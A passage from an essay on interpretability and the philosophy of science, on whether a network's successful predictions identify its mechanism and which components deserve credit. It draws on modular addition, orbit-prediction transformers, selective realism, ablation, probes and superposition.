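The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two numbers lie opposite each other, this distance is zero and the midpoint doesn't identify their sum. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different step angles. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

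"The Clock and the Pizza" identifies the pizza algorithm in a network whose attention was fixed in advance, and the clock in one with ordinary attention. For the network with fixed attention, the paper isolates each circle in turn and compares the resulting scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. A researcher who had thought only of the clock might well have accepted 75% as a rough fit.

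Later work disputes that these are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded both original networks and trained hundreds of new ones for *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025). They grouped the neurons that used the same circle and plotted the inputs to each group's activation functions. In both original networks, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions, and the points formed the same disc. Adding two points on a circle gives this shape, so they conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds that pizza and clock networks share a more abstract algorithm, despite low-level differences.

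The 2023 measurements still need an explanation, though. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on how far apart the two inputs were in the pizza network, and much less so in the clock network. The two networks could share a first step and differ later, in which case whether they have one mechanism or two depends on how finely one describes them. Either way, both networks place numbers on a circle, but whether one of them multiplies coordinates remains uncertain.

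The rival mechanisms differ more in *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026), which compares a lookup table for modular addition with a shared rule. The table stores a separate set of scores for every pair of inputs, while the rule stores one set and shifts it for each pair so that the correct answer gets the highest score. Lžičař considers a table and a rule that make identical predictions with identical confidence, so no test of their answers can tell them apart, but they respond differently to small changes.

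If the inputs are the numbers 0 to 6, then p, the number of possible values, is 7. There are 7 × 7 = 49 pairs of inputs, and for each pair the model gives a score to each of the 7 possible answers. Adding the same amount to all seven scores doesn't change the probabilities, so each set of scores can change the predictions in only 6 independent ways. The lookup table has 49 separate sets, which gives 49 × 6 = 294 independent ways, while the shared rule has one set, which gives 6. For any p, the counts are p²(p − 1) for the lookup table and p − 1 for the shared rule.

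Each number is a count of the independent ways that small changes to the mechanism can shift the predictions. When p is 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1. Someone could edit the lookup table to slightly lower the model's confidence in that sum without affecting the other 48. With the shared rule, any edit that lowers confidence in that sum lowers it equally for all 49. Adding unused parameters or storing the rule twice doesn't change the count.

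Lžičař then measured the count in trained networks that got every sum right. With p = 7, an ordinary network allowed 294 independent changes, and a network built to share its scores allowed 6. Untrained networks with random weights gave the same counts, so the difference doesn't show that the ordinary network had learned a lookup table. The ordinary network also gave 6 when Lžičař considered only the changes that a shared rule would permit. The count therefore depends on which changes an investigator allows. An investigator can use it to measure the difference between two proposed mechanisms, but not to find out which of them a network uses.

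### Two networks that draw the same skull

The two skull-drawing networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* also respond differently to changes in a single weight. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. The researchers rewrote this network in a standard layered form, then trained a second network with the same layout to copy its picture. Changing certain single weights in the bred network opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. Changing any single weight in the trained network only distorted the picture.

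They call the trained network's separate and tangled pathways "fractured" and "entangled". One objection is that the trained network may be just as orderly, but along directions that combine many neurons, so it only seems disordered when neurons are viewed one by one. To test this, they plotted the activations along their main directions of variation and moved the weights in random directions. The difference between the two networks remained. This is good evidence that such pairs of networks exist, but it comes from a few small networks that each draw one picture.

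There is much less evidence of fracture in language models. The researchers asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered correctly in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 all three times, an error that a test using only stationery would not have revealed. We would expect these results if the model counted stationery and birds by different procedures, but a few wrong answers can't establish that it did.

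### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict a physical system almost perfectly without using the law that governs it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting a sun, then trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. The training set contained 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system. On systems outside the training set, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

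According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that already worked with Newtonian quantities should learn to predict this force from a few examples. They trained the model further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

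Next they trained it on forces from 10,000 simulated solar systems and looked for the law its answers followed, using symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

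A weakness of the force test is that the formula needs the planet's mass, which a model that sees only positions has little chance to work out because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The comparison model received the masses directly. But not having the masses doesn't easily explain why three of the five formulas contain no distance, since the model could have learned distances from the positions.

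Part of the explanation may be how the model received those positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own randomly chosen vector, so the model started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from these vectors captured only 86% of its variation, and a model can't compute gravity without accurate distances.

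Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates, adding random noise to make the models more stable, and varied how many past positions each model could see. They then fitted linear formulas, called probes, to try to read physical quantities from the activations. They looked for the force, which Newton's approach uses, and the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, which Kepler's older approach uses. The table gives the share of variation that the best probes captured.

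| Past positions the model sees | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Error in predicted orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

A model given two positions can estimate where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all Newton's method requires. A model given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The ellipse models predicted better, because noise in any single position matters less when there are many. Choosing between these models by accuracy would have favored the one with the less precise trace of the governing law. A probe only shows that a quantity is present in the activations, so these results don't prove that either model computes its predictions the way its label suggests.

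Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason for such results by studying models trained on the board game Othello. About 90% or more of the models' top predictions were legal moves. When they trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, so telling them apart does little to improve a model's move predictions.

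### How often the best predictor is the right one

All these cases show that rivals exist. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often a rival predicts best. They tested a common method in psychology and neuroscience, in which researchers compare several networks with human data and treat the best predictor as the best model of what goes on in people's heads. The data came from a task in which people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. Researchers usually first adjust each network with a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes its activations to fit the data. After this adjustment, several quite different networks predicted the human choices about equally well.

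Nobody knows which network, if any, correctly describes how people choose, so Avitan and Golan created data for which they knew the right model. They first fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices. Then they used one network at a time to generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as real people show. They fitted all 20 networks afresh to these artificial choices, including the network that had generated them, and scored each one on choices left out of the fit. If predictive success identified the right model, the network that generated the data would always score highest.

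With a few thousand choices, the network that had generated the data won less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, which is typical of a small experiment, it won less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million it won less than 80% of the time, and when Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the figure levelled off near 70%. Picking one of the 20 at random would be right 5% of the time, so predictive success was still strong evidence of which network had generated the data. But one network, a version of CLIP, repeatedly won on data that other networks had generated, so the errors were not random.

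Much of the problem came from the adjustment step. Limiting how freely each network could adjust to the data made the right one easier to identify but lowered every network's accuracy. Interpretability researchers face a similar tradeoff when they fit a flexible explanation to a network's activations. Avitan and Golan also made the problem easier than it is in practice by always including the right network among the candidates, which a real study may not do.

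### Whether harder tasks leave fewer options

One could object that these examples are too simple. Many mechanisms can pass one narrow test, but very few could pass thousands of hard and varied ones. The range of possible mechanisms should therefore shrink as models get better at more things.

Some evidence supports this. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, which it could not have done by looking up known answers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that well-known failures of earlier reasoning models came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. In the odd-one-out study, more data made the right network win more often. The networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on modular addition, with fixed or ordinary attention, nearly all formed the same disc, although they started from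 different random weights.

Other results count against the reply. The orbit model was trained on millions of different solar systems and still didn't learn Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also trained models to follow something moving left and right along a short line. With five positions on the line, the models' top predictions were always legal moves. But the more positions there were, the less the models relied on the true position when they learned a new task. Making the original task harder left more room for other mechanisms, even though the models still did it perfectly. Better performance can also hide a difference that used to be visible. A larger model might count both pencils and geese correctly but still use a separate procedure for each.

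McCormick's argument suggests that a new kind of case rules out a rival mechanism only if the rival gives a different answer on it. Data with many measurements per case tend to cover only a small part of the possible combinations, and mechanisms that agree on that part can disagree elsewhere. More data from the same part improve the estimates without ruling out any rivals. The unit distance problem ruled out a store of known answers as the mechanism, but it doesn't distinguish between the many procedures that could have found a new proof. So whether the remaining rivals disagree about the tests matters more than how hard or numerous the tests are.

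### How to look for rivals

The most direct way to find a rival mechanism is to retrain the network with new random seeds, since any run that scores equally well may contain one. For example, among the ten runs of Pythia-160m that He and colleagues examined, some needed only one attention head to carry the answer, while one run needed five. If a component appears in only some of the successful runs, success at the task doesn't require it. The original network may still use that component, so this result weakens the argument from predictive success but doesn't refute the claim about that network.

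Changing only the random seed may not produce enough variety. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues kept the two inputs to modular addition side by side instead of combining them, the networks formed a doughnut-shaped surface rather than a disc. Someone who had changed only the seeds in the other designs could have concluded that the disc was the only possible arrangement. Changing the architecture and training data as well is worthwhile if resources allow.

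Another check is to make small changes inside the network and see which answers change together. The researcher should write down beforehand what each mechanism implies, since almost any pattern can seem to fit afterwards. Lžičař tried this on transformers built with Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into network weights, so the true intermediate steps were known. He recorded how the output scores changed when he removed one step, and tested which pair of directions in activation space best explained the changes. The true pair explained them almost perfectly on new inputs, while pairs from other steps did badly. But the best of 500 random pairs came fairly close, and at the final output all 500 did as well as the true pair. A close fit is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared it with many alternatives, and this kind of test works better on intermediate steps than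 at the output.

Researchers can also look for inputs outside the training range on which the candidate mechanisms would give different predictions. Suppose a passing star nudges a planet into a new orbit. A model that works from the last two positions should predict the new orbit correctly almost at once. A model that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions should make errors for a while, because most of those positions belong to the old orbit. If a lookup table and a shared rule give the same output on every possible input, no such test exists, and researchers can tell them apart only by making changes inside the network.

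Before running any of these tests on a real network, it helps to copy Avitan and Golan's method on a small scale. The researcher builds a simple version of each rival mechanism, generates data from it, and checks whether the planned test identifies the mechanism that produced the data. If the test fails here, where the answer is known, it can't establish which mechanism BERT uses.

The obvious rival to the Dublin claim is still that the computation is spread over many neurons and the two neurons only add to the total. The two mechanisms differ in how much removing those neurons should change the answer, and perhaps in whether a retrained BERT would have a similarly small group. McCormick recommends that researchers who can't rule out a rival report it alongside their own explanation.

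## Deciding which parts of a successful model deserve the credit

Even when a search finds no rival mechanisms, a network produces its correct answers as a whole, and some of its components may have contributed nothing. Scientific theories raise the same problem, because a prediction usually depends on many assumptions.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, gives the example of Newton's theory of light. Newton thought that light consists of tiny, fast projectiles, which water and other transparent materials attract and repel. Together with several further assumptions, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly there. Duhem concluded that at least one of the assumptions had to be wrong, but that the experiment didn't show which. A physicist could have kept the idea of projectiles and changed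 the account of how water acts on them. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to infer the illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

Duhem was writing about failed predictions, where the difficulty is knowing which assumption to blame. It can be just as hard to know which assumption deserves the credit for a success. Let A and B be independent claims that together make up a theory, each with a probability of 0.5. Suppose that a prediction depends only on A, and comes true 90% of the time if A is true and 10% of the time if A is false. After a success, Bayes' theorem gives

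P(A|S) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The probability of the whole theory, "A and B", rises from 0.25 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The success is therefore good evidence for the theory as a whole, but the probability of B is still 0.5. Now suppose instead that the prediction needs both claims, so that it comes true 90% of the time if both are true and 10% of the time otherwise. In that case B does gain from the success:

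| Claim | Before the test | After a success that depends only on A | After a success that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The theory becomes more probable in both cases, so the increase alone doesn't show whether B deserves any credit. For that, we have to know how the prediction depended on B.

A successful prediction can also make B more probable indirectly if A and B aren't independent. If B is true in 80% of the cases where A is true and in 20% of the cases where A is false, a success raises the probability of B to 0.74, even though the prediction didn't use B. Anyone who extends credit from one part of a network to another needs a reason to think that the claims about them are correlated in this way.

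### Believing only the parts that did the work

*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists twelve theories that were once successful but whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, refer to nothing. One explained heat by caloric, an indestructible fluid that supposedly flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Others relied on the ether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experiment confirmed this surprising prediction. If theories about things that don't exist can succeed like this, success looks like a poor reason to believe a theory. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

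In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Psillos first shortens Laudan's list. He counts a theory as successful only if it predicted something its author had not used in building it, and he leaves out theories from sciences that were still immature. Caloric and the ether remain on the list, and for these he uses a strategy he calls *divide et impera*, "divide and rule". He argues that the theories' successes came from parts that later science kept, and that the abandoned parts contributed nothing. Philip Kitcher had drawn a similar distinction in 1993 between "working posits", which scientists use in solving problems, and "presuppositional posits", which only seem necessary for the solutions to be true. He put the ether in the second group. Selective realism is the view that a theory's success supports only its working parts.

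Psillos gives a test for working parts. Suppose that a hypothesis H, together with other hypotheses H′ and some background assumptions, implies a prediction P. H is indispensable to the prediction if

1. H′ and the background assumptions don't imply P without H, and
2. no other available hypothesis that is consistent with them can replace H in the derivation.

The second condition needs a restriction, because anyone could replace H with a made-up hypothesis that includes P as an assumption. Psillos therefore requires a replacement to have some independent motivation and the potential to explain something.

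Pierre-Simon Laplace's work on sound shows how the test applies to the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid. Laplace worked within that theory and correctly predicted how sound travels through air by assuming that the process is adiabatic, meaning that the air warms and cools as sound passes but exchanges no heat with its surroundings. Physicists still accept that assumption. Psillos argues that Laplace's derivation needed it but did not need heat to be a fluid, so the derivation's success did not support that part of the theory.

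Laudan anticipated this kind of reply and thought realists would have to give up too much to make it. Realists had usually held that evidence for a theory supports everything in it, including its claims about unobservable things. If tests bear on only some parts of a theory, its deepest claims may be among the untested ones. Selective realists accept this consequence and, in the example above, give up B to keep A.

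John Worrall divides theories differently. He argues that what survived from Fresnel's ether theory into James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field was its structure, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains, is more than its successful predictions but less than its full theoretical content. For light that passes from air into glass, for example, Fresnel gave the size of the reflected wave relative to the incoming one, for one direction of polarisation, as

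sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r is the angle at which it continues through the glass. Maxwell's theory gives the same formula. For Fresnel the formula described the movement of the ether, and for Maxwell it described the strength of a field.

Under Worrall's version, we would credit a pattern of relations in a neural network, not the particular components that implement it. Many of the networks trained on modular addition arrange the numbers in a circle, regardless of which neurons form it. Someone could credit the circle without crediting any one neuron. But the Dublin claim is about two specific neurons, so it would need more support than crediting a pattern requires.

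### Picking out the working parts beforehand

The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) argues that defences like these achieve only "Pyrrhic victories". His main objection is that realists use hindsight to identify which parts of an old theory produced its success. They know which parts later science kept, so they can always credit those parts with the success. If they choose this way, it is no surprise that the credited parts are the ones that survived, and the method is useless for a current theory, because nobody knows which of its parts later science will keep.

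Psillos raises the same problem for Kitcher, whose idle posits seem to be just the ones that scientists later abandoned. Psillos answers that scientists themselves identify the working parts of a theory at the time. According to him, Laplace and Antoine Lavoisier trusted the laws their predictions relied on but were cautious about whether heat was really a fluid. If so, a realist can consult the scientists' own judgments without knowing what happened later.

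Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, argues against Psillos that beliefs about caloric as a material substance were central to the theory's successes. Cañas shows that this disagreement is partly about how to interpret what Lavoisier and the chemist Joseph Black wrote about heat being a material substance. If historians can't agree on what these scientists believed, those beliefs are an unreliable guide to which parts of the theory produced its successes.

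In *Understanding the selective realist defence against the pmi* (the "pmi" is the pessimistic induction), Peter Vickers argues that realists can answer historical counterexamples by showing that certain abandoned claims never deserved belief, without also having to say which claims did. He adds that a claim can contribute to a theory's predictions without deserving belief. Suppose someone predicts the temperature of a mixture of hot and cold water from the claim that heat is an indestructible fluid. The prediction follows from that claim, but the calculation uses only a weaker claim that it implies, that the total amount of heat stays the same during mixing. The prediction's success therefore supports only the weaker claim.

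This is a good defence against Laudan's list, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide what to rely on next. They need a criterion they can apply before knowing which parts will survive. Psillos's answer relies on the judgment of scientists such as Laplace about which parts of their own theories mattered. It isn't available for a neural network such as BERT, because nobody wrote its weights and so no author can say which of them mattered.

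Interpretability researchers also rely on hindsight when they decide what counts as a working part after seeing the results. Dai and colleagues, for example, chose their cut-off so that only a few neurons per fact remained. That is a reasonable way to find candidates, but the small number remaining is not evidence that facts depend on so few neurons. Researchers could instead specify the behaviour and the minimum effect size beforehand, then use the results to determine how many components qualify.

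### Whether a network has parts to credit

Psillos's test assumes that a theory consists of separate claims. Duede doubts that a deep network has anything comparable. He contrasts fine-grained models, in which most parts stand for something in the world, with highly idealised ones, in which most parts don't. In a simple linear regression, each coefficient stands for the effect of one factor. In a lattice gas, an idealised model of fluids, everything happens at points on a grid. The model reproduces large-scale flow even though real fluids have no grid. Duede thinks we have no good reason to treat deep networks as fine-grained.

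One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Researchers found that its first layer grouped elements by their position in the periodic table, while later layers responded more to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that this conclusion assumes the layers represent chemistry at all, which is what it was meant to show. The layers could just be transforming numbers in a way that makes the prediction easier.

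Duede goes further, arguing that if a network spreads every piece of content over all its units, changing any single weight changes all of that content, and only the network as a whole can represent anything. He compares this to a Fourier transform, which describes a signal by the frequencies it contains. Changing the signal at one moment affects the whole description. He also points out that one extra training example, a different learning rate or a second run could have given a unit another role. He concludes that there is no reason to expect single units to have stable meanings. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask which neurons deserve the credit for "Dublin".

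Interpretability researchers have found a lot of local structure, though. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) mentions neurons in language models that respond to places, expressions of time or grammatical structures, and internal states that track entities and their relations. The experiments on Qwen3-0.6B and Pythia-160m also count against the strongest form of Duede's argument. If every unit were about equally involved in every answer, random neurons should have mattered as much as selected ones, and no attention head could have carried an answer alone. Every weight may have some effect on every output, but those effects can differ enormously in size.

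The experiments support crediting a component with part of a model's success, which requires only that it contributed more than other components did. Duede could reply that such results are only about function. He accepts that single neurons in the brain are sensitive to particular things, but denies that this lets anyone infer a detailed model of the world from the brain's wiring. That reply is fair against the claim that a neuron tracks something in the world, but crediting a component doesn't depend on that claim.

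The point about accidents of training is right, as the differences between the ten Pythia runs show, but less follows from it than Duede suggests. The weights of a trained network no longer change, so a component can have a definite role in that network even if it would have had a different one after another run. But we can't assume that a result about one run holds for the next.

The Fourier comparison also works against the argument, because whether something is local or spread out can depend on how one describes it. A sharp click happens at a single moment but contains a very wide range of frequencies. Similarly, information that a network spreads over thousands of neurons may lie along a single direction in activation space, which is one reason researchers study directions as well as neurons.

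### Networks as toy models

Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, agrees that networks are highly idealised but thinks we can still learn about the world from them. She compares them to toy models, which are extremely simple and leave out most features of the thing they model. In Thomas Schelling's toy model of segregation, people on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and the board ends up segregated. No real city works like this, because on the board moving is free and there is no institutional racism. Even so, the model supports the claim that weak preferences about neighbours can make a city prone to segregation.

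Sullivan draws on James Nguyen's view that a model represents its subject if there is a key that translates facts about the model into true claims about the subject. We can learn as much about Barack Obama from a photograph with inverted colours as from a normal one, as long as we know to invert the colours back. On this view, a network's weights and neurons don't have to stand for anything, as long as high-level facts about the network translate into true claims. For a network that classifies pictures of moles, an interpretability method might show which features of a picture contributed most to the verdict "melanoma", and this would translate into the claim that such features may be signs of melanoma. Sullivan adds that without outside evidence a claim like this usually describes only a possibility, and that the interpretability method is itself an idealised model that can fail.

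Sullivan's view therefore makes it easier to credit the whole model and the features of its input, but it gives little help in crediting components. Even if the melanoma network is right because of the pigmentation in the picture, we can't infer from this which neurons were involved. Sullivan's account would not support the Dublin claim unless someone also had a key for those two neurons.

### Giving credit to the architecture

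Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that people don't use networks the way they use toy models. Someone who reasons with Schelling's checkerboard treats its squares as homes and its pieces as residents. Someone who uses a network usually just reads off the prediction, and there are no agreed rules for matching its internal parts to the world. Kieval holds that if engineers apply a generic network to a scientific problem without using knowledge of the subject, the network gives only weak grounds for conclusions about that subject, however well it predicts.

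Kieval thinks the architecture can fill part of this gap. When engineers use what they know about a subject to restrict what a network can learn, they have some reason to expect the network to pick up real structure in that subject. For example, AlphaFold2 works with estimated distances between amino acids, and its designers built in the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization" because it connects the network to its subject without anyone having to interpret what the network has learned.

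This account does better than selective realism at providing a criterion that can be applied beforehand, because the designers chose the constraint before training and gave a reason for it. They can also test whether the constraint deserves credit by training another network without it. But the credit covers only what people designed, not the weights that AlphaFold2 learned, and Kieval accepts that the content of those weights remains mostly inaccessible. The account gives no reason to credit the Dublin neurons, because BERT's design includes no such constraint.

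A model with a well-motivated design doesn't always predict best. Among the models trained on simulated orbits, those whose design suited Newton's method predicted less accurately than those given a longer history.

Kieval also criticises interpretability methods such as probes and activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. These methods can show that a network uses certain information, but they explain the model and don't by themselves support conclusions about the world. This is a serious objection if the aim is to learn about proteins from AlphaFold2, but it matters less for the Dublin claim, which is only about what BERT contains.

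### Comparing ablation with the philosophers' test

Ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or some other value, looks like an experimental version of Psillos's test. Psillos asks whether a prediction would still follow without a certain hypothesis, and an ablation study tests whether a network still gives the right answer without a certain component. Both apply to one specific success, since a part that was idle in one prediction may have been essential to another. Researchers using ablation also have an advantage over Duhem's doctor, because they can make as many copies of a network as they like, remove a different part from each one and leave the original intact.

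We can inspect a derivation line by line, and removing one premise doesn't change the meaning of the others. If we delete Newton's claim that the centre of mass of the universe is at rest, the law of gravitation still implies what it did before. But ablating a network component can change what later components compute, because they now receive different inputs, possibly ones they never received in training. If the answer gets worse, the removed component may have supplied something the answer needed, or its absence may have disrupted the rest of the network.

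Removing a component from a network also differs from deleting a premise from a derivation because the researcher has to choose a replacement value. Later components always receive some number, and zero may be as unusual for them as any other. The results can depend on this choice. For example, the twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B appeared to contribute to the answer when their values were replaced with zero, but not when they were replaced with values from another question about a capital.

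A component can contribute to a model's success even if removing it changes nothing. If two attention heads both carry the answer "Mary" and either is enough, removing one has no effect, but removing both makes the network fail. A researcher who tests them one at a time will see no sign that either contributes. Theories can have similar redundancy, and a hypothesis that appears in only one of two separate derivations of a prediction isn't indispensable by Psillos's test either. But a physicist can read both derivations and see that each works, while the researcher sees only an unchanged answer. The answer may also stay the same because the remaining components change what they do in a way that makes up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

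Another difference is that a prediction either follows from a set of premises or it doesn't, whereas the effect of ablation is usually a matter of degree. For instance, removing the neurons associated with a fact from BERT can make the right answer less probable but leave it ranked first. Those neurons are not indispensable on a strict reading of Psillos's test, because BERT still gives the right answer without them, but on a looser standard they contribute by making that answer more probable. The test doesn't include a rule for which standard to apply to a network, so researchers have to choose one and defend it.

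Finally, a hypothesis that passes Psillos's test deserves some belief because it is a claim about the world, which can be approximately true. With a neuron, only the researcher's description of what it does can be true in this way, and Vickers's point about working claims applies to that description as well. The calculation about mixing hot and cold water didn't support the claim that heat is a fluid. Similarly, evidence that Qwen3-0.6B needs its twelve neurons doesn't show that they store capitals.

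## Choosing which components to test

A trained network does not come with labelled parts, so an investigator must decide what counts as a component before ablating one. Methods for dividing the network differ in how much they assume about where its computation is located. Those that assume little produce large, vague candidates. As the assumptions increase, the candidates look more meaningful, but it becomes harder to tell whether the meaning comes from the network or from the method.

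### Modules, attention heads and neurons

A network's architecture already divides it into modules. AlphaFold2's Evoformer, for example, has its own inputs and outputs and a documented purpose. Researchers don't have to search for it, so it can't be an artifact of a search method. But its learned weights may do something other than what the engineers intended. The Evoformer is also too large a component to answer most questions. AlphaFold2's second stage uses the tables that the Evoformer produces, so AlphaFold2 would surely fail without it. That failure would not show whether some part of the Evoformer detects helices.

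In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) measured how using larger components affects a circuit's faithfulness to a language model. They built circuits of many sizes and averaged the gap between each circuit's faithfulness and a perfect score, so 0 is best. On the task with Mary and John, random circuits in GPT-2 had an average gap of 0.75. The best circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks had an average gap of 0.27, while circuits made of single connections between those parts had one of 0.02. Including a whole block brings in all of its outgoing connections, even those irrelevant to the task.

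Neurons are a finer unit that still requires no extra training. Arora and colleagues expect them to be meaningful because an MLP applies its nonlinear function σ to each neuron's value separately, which encourages training to line features up with single neurons. Nothing similar encourages features to line up with single entries in the MLP's output vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. Earlier studies had used those output entries as their "neurons", which made neurons look like a worse unit than they are.

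The task in that comparison was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the full model's margin, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Arora and colleagues also traced the model's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons. They hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer as expected for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. These interventions are good evidence about the 23 neurons, but the six groups leave out the other 234.

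Attention heads can be a poor unit for a different reason. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that functions such as attending to the previous token were spread over several heads of a small language model. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of each function.

### Three features in two dimensions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron.

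Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to represent three topics: Ireland, rain and chess. It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

Ireland = (1, 0)

rain = (−0.5, 0.87)

chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is neuron 1's activation, and the second is neuron 2's. Later layers can read a topic by multiplying each activation by the matching entry in that topic's direction and adding the results.

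| Topics in the text | Activations | Reading for Ireland | Reading for rain | Reading for chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rain | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Ireland and rain | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one topic is present, the layer works perfectly, because the next function can set the negative readings to zero. When two topics occur together, each reads at half strength. When all three occur, they cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that rarely occur together.

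Both neurons are polysemantic here, which makes ablation results hard to interpret. If the text is about rain and someone sets neuron 2 to zero, the activations become (−0.5, 0). The readouts for rain and chess are then both 0.25, so the ablation has weakened the rain signal and added a weak chess signal. A researcher who tested only texts about rain could call neuron 2 a rain neuron, or a chess neuron if they tested only texts about chess.

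### Directions found by a probe

If features are directions, an investigator can look for a feature's direction with a probe, the kind of linear formula used to recover forces from the orbit models. To find a direction for rain, they would fit the probe to activations on inputs labelled as about rain or not, and its coefficients would give a candidate direction. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers widely used probes between 2016 and 2019 to test whether grammatical categories or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations.

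A probe is cheap and can find a feature that is spread over thousands of neurons. But the investigator has to know what to look for, and the model may not use the information that the probe finds. Suppose that a language model is adding 17 and 25, and that one layer has merely copied the last digits, 7 and 5. A probe that computes

7 + 5 − 9.5

gets a positive number, and for any two digits the result is positive exactly when the sum requires carrying a one. The probe would therefore predict the carry perfectly, although the probe did the addition and the model might never compute a carry at all.

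Researchers can search for directions that a model uses by intervening on its activations. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they first write down the algorithm they suspect, including a variable such as the carry in addition. They then look for directions along which copying activations from one run into another changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. Suppose the model is adding 17 and 25, and researchers copy in only the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero. The model should then answer 32 instead of 42. If the copied direction held the sum of the last digits instead of the carry, the 2 would probably change as well.

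Mueller and colleagues ran this test on two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer gave the predicted answer 65% of the time, while the results in Gemma 2 2B were no better than chance. The models may add without a separate carry, or they may represent the carry in a form that no set of directions captures.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small auxiliary network that turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations z₁, z₂ and so on, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

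x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and b is a constant vector. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which the autoencoder minimises on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

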